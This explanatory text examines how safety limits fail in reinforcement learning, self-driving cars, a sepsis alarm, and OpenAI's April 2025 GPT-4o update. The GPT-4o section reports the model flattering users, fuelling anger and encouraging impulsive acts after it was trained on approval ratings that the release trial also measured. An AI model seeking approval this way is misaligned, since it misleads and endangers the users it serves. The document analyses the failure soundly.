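A limit on total cost does not restrict when the costs occur. Suppose the delivery company gives a cost of 1 to each decision that leaves a robot too close to someone, and allows a total of 8 per trip. One robot passes too close to eight people, for one decision each. Another follows the same person too closely for eight decisions in a row. Both meet the limit, but the second is more likely to frighten or trip someone.

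Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates the two, which they call expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They calculate it from the episodes that an agent goes through during training:

1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
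2. Take the largest of these values in each batch of episodes.
3. Average the results over many batches.

In one illustration, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest run is 8 steps on one and 3 on the other. If both episodes last 50 steps, dividing the longest run by the episode length gives 0.16 and 0.06.

In the experiments, Eckel and colleagues averaged only the highest tenth of the batch values and treated each third of training separately. In one task, an agent had to get as close as possible to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone, with a limit of 5 unsafe steps per episode. On the hardest version, the training algorithms CPO and WCSAC had the same share of unsafe steps, but their runs were very different.

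| Measure | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of all training steps | 11% | 11% |
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average cost after training (limit 5) | 8.28 | 0.01 |

Late in training, WCSAC's longest runs still lasted about half an episode, compared with about a fifth for CPO. WCSAC did worse even though the comparison favours it, since its longest run was picked from one episode per batch and CPO's from ten. These figures are averages over only three training runs.

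The last row shows that EMCC is a poor predictor of how safe the finished policy will be. WCSAC had longer violations than CPO during training but ended well within the limit, while CPO ended over it. A third algorithm had only short violations late in training (0.19) because it had settled on a direct route through the forbidden zone, at a cost of 9 per episode. EMCC therefore matters most to a company that trains its robots among real people, and it can't replace a limit on total cost.

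A system can also meet a limit on the total if its episodes end early, and dividing by episode length guards against this. In a simulated hopping task, episodes that ended early had low totals simply because they had fewer steps. Similarly, a delivery robot that breaks down halfway through its trips would have fewer contacts per trip.

The delivery company could cut its limit from 8 to 3. This would prevent long runs of unsafe steps on any trip that stays within the limit, but it would also rule out eight brief and fairly harmless approaches. It would be better to cap the longest run separately, or to make each consecutive unsafe step count more than the last. If consecutive steps count as 1, 2, 3 and so on, eight in a row add up to 36, while eight isolated ones still add up to 8.

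### A cost target that had no effect

Tightening a limit helps only if the system changes its behaviour in response. The Constrained Decision Transformer, a model that learns from recorded episodes, takes a target for total cost as one of its inputs, so an operator who wants safer behaviour can lower the target without retraining.

In *Certified Safety Curation*, their work on selecting safe episodes for training, Haroon and Fleming trained the model on complete sets of recorded data, with three training runs per task. They then ran it with targets from the full limit down to a fifth of it, using 100 test episodes for each target. On eight navigation tasks with a limit of 25, the model exceeded the limit at every target.

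| Task | Average cost with a target of 25 | Average cost with a target of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 37.8 | 40.9 |
| CarGoal2 | 65.2 | 62.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 35.7 | 30.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 64.8 | 51.7 |
| PointButton1 | 101.2 | 100.4 |
| PointButton2 | 97.0 | 103.3 |
| CarButton1 | 96.0 | 88.2 |
| CarButton2 | 112.9 | 114.9 |

On three of the tasks, cutting the target cost to a fifth slightly increased the actual cost, but the same adjustment worked well elsewhere. On one circling task, lowering the target from 25 to 5 reduced the cost from 32.2 to 10.2. The cost for a swimming robot, which had slightly exceeded its limit of 20, fell to 6.9.

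Haroon and Fleming think the model looks for a combination of high reward and low cost that the navigation data don't contain. At least two of the datasets contain safe episodes, but these earned much less reward. Retraining the model on their certified selection of CarGoal1 episodes brought it within the limit but cut its reward from 26 to 7.5. They had to switch off one step of the usual training method to do this, but the improvement came from the change in data, because the model stayed far over the limit when they switched off the same step and used the full data.

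The limit of 25 was not too loose here. The target is only an input to a learned model, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a limit. The delivery company would have to measure the contact rate at two or more targets before relying on such a control. It would need about 3,100 trips at each target to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, according to the sample-size formula from Microsoft's rollouts.

### Uber's braking rules

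On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the driving system, and one human operator was in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and described the system's emergency rules in detail.

The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required the car to brake harder than 7 m/s², or to change its braking faster than 5 m/s³, a quantity that engineers call jerk. In an emergency, it followed three steps:

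1. Hold back braking for one second, while the system checks the hazard and looks for another path, or the operator takes over.
2. If braking within the two limits can still prevent the collision, brake.
3. If not, sound an alert and slow down gradually.

Uber told investigators that it added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies but received no alert when the delay began.

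The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It recognised that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. The delay used up one second of that time, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

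We can estimate how much the braking rules mattered from the speeds in the report. When the system detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 m/s², it needed about 27 metres to stop, so the system classified the collision as unavoidable. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly. The jerk limit of 5 m/s³ made the braking much weaker, because the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

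| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Immediate braking up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |

By this estimate, relaxing the jerk limit would have reduced the speed more than removing the delay would have. Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the third step still ruled out hard braking when a collision was unavoidable. All three rules tightly restricted what the car could do to avoid a collision, which left only a loose limit on the harm it could do to someone in front of it.

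Better braking rules would probably have made the crash less severe, but earlier recognition could have prevented it. The sensors reported no failures, but the software that interpreted their data didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber simulated the crash with a later version of its software, which identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself, but the NTSB also criticised how the earlier software handled pedestrians.

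Uber had also weakened the other protections. It had switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two operators to one. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

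When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had removed the delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking even when it could only soften a collision. It also kept Volvo's braking system active, put a second person back in the car and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often they would occur at 45 mph, the speed for which Uber had originally chosen the rules.

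False alarms tend to loosen such settings, because engineers see needless braking far more often than braking that saves someone. Suppose only one in 1,000 emergency stops by the delivery robots is necessary, and each needless stop costs 50 cents. The company then spends about €500 on needless stops for every contact it prevents. If it values preventing a contact at the earlier average of €400, it will conclude that the robots should hesitate before stopping. But contacts that call for an emergency stop are probably worse than average. If one in fifty causes an injury valued at €100,000, their average cost is at least €2,000, which makes the hesitation a mistake.

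### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla released an update to its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software that let cars roll through some junctions with stop signs. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, sets out seven conditions for this:

- The driver had enabled the feature.
- The junction had stop signs on every approach.
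- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The car detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The filing gives no reason for choosing 5.6 mph. It equals 2.5 metres per second, so an engineer may have picked a round number in metric units.

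Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla planned to disable the feature with a software update starting in early February. The filing says that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. It doesn't call the behaviour illegal, but Green Car Reports, which noted that several states let cyclists make rolling stops, knew of none that let cars do so.

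Unlike Uber's car, Tesla's feature had caused no crashes or injuries that the company knew of in the 15 months since its release. This is weak evidence of safety, because the filing doesn't include the number of junctions the cars rolled through. Collisions should also be rare at such a low speed with nobody apparently nearby, even if the feature is unacceptable.

In this case, whether the feature looks safe depends on the choice of cost. It appears to have a perfect record if the designer records a cost only for collisions. If the cost is 1 whenever a car fails to stop at a stop sign, every use of the feature is a violation, and the only speed that satisfies the law is zero. A limit based on the incumbent, human drivers, could have missed this, since many of them also roll through stop signs.

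A hand-set rule of this kind is easy to correct once someone objects. But two of the seven conditions relied on the car to detect other road users. If the software had missed a person, or misclassified them as Uber's software did, the car could still have made a rolling stop.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

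OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

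The update then went through four kinds of review:

| Review | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | They weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | No block | They focused mainly on harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Its measures didn't show sycophancy in enough detail |
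| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy |

OpenAI had to choose between the favourable measurements and the experts' unease, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that learns to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. The delivery company would make the same mistake if it trained its robots on customers' ratings and then used those ratings to decide whether the robots were safe for pedestrians.

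Stricter thresholds would not have stopped the release, because OpenAI had no limit on sycophancy to tighten. None of its pre-deployment tests specifically tracked that learned behaviour. The company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems, but that work was not yet part of the release process. A smaller first stage might not have helped either, since the trial with few users had already given a favourable result.

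OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. Testers' judgement can now count against a release even when the measurements look good. This is a sensible response to a harm that nobody can yet measure well, but the people in charge must still decide how much unease is enough to block a release. OpenAI's account gives no rate of sycophantic answers before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was or what limit would have caught it.

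### Epic's sepsis alarm

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, makes a sepsis alarm that calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Health systems commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

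Outside evaluations of the first version gave very uneven results. Researchers often measure such models by the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range from 0.47 to 0.83. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic prescriptions to predict sepsis. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a high score could reflect that suspicion.

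In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis alarm, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. For each system, they found the threshold at which the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
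| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged visits that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more than 40% of its cases, and if Emory used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have more false alarms. Even after adjusting the model to their own records, hospitals still needed to choose their own thresholds.

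The 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The test left them out because Epic advises against using their early scores. If the alarm catches 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan, it catches only about 42% of all cases there. Staff may recognise many of the excluded patients without an alarm, but a hospital that wants to limit missed cases needs to know which patients the percentage covers.

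A lower threshold would catch more cases but add alerts to an already heavy load. In 1,000 Michigan visits, the alarm would correctly flag about 25 patients with sepsis, miss 16 and wrongly flag about 160 others. Staff also see repeated alerts for the same patient. When Wong and colleagues counted each score above the threshold separately, only 2% to 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours. They recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period such as eight hours. As with Uber's delay, a hospital should check how many real emergencies staff would miss while alerts are silenced.

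The second version was clearly better than the first when both were tested on the same patients. Depending on the health system, the first version had a 65% to 84% chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without it, while the second had an 82% to 92% chance. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the visits flagged by the first version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the second. But in August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version, while 95 used the second. The study measured only how well the alarm predicted sepsis, not whether patients recovered more often.

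A hospital is much better able than the delivery company to test its number in advance. It can calculate the scores in the background without alerting anyone, as the four health systems did with the first version after they switched, and then see which patients developed sepsis. Suppose a hospital requires an alarm to miss no more than 40% of cases, and a threshold it chose beforehand misses 30% of those in its sample. About 80 sepsis cases would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the threshold meets the limit. At Michigan's rate, that many cases occur in about a week.
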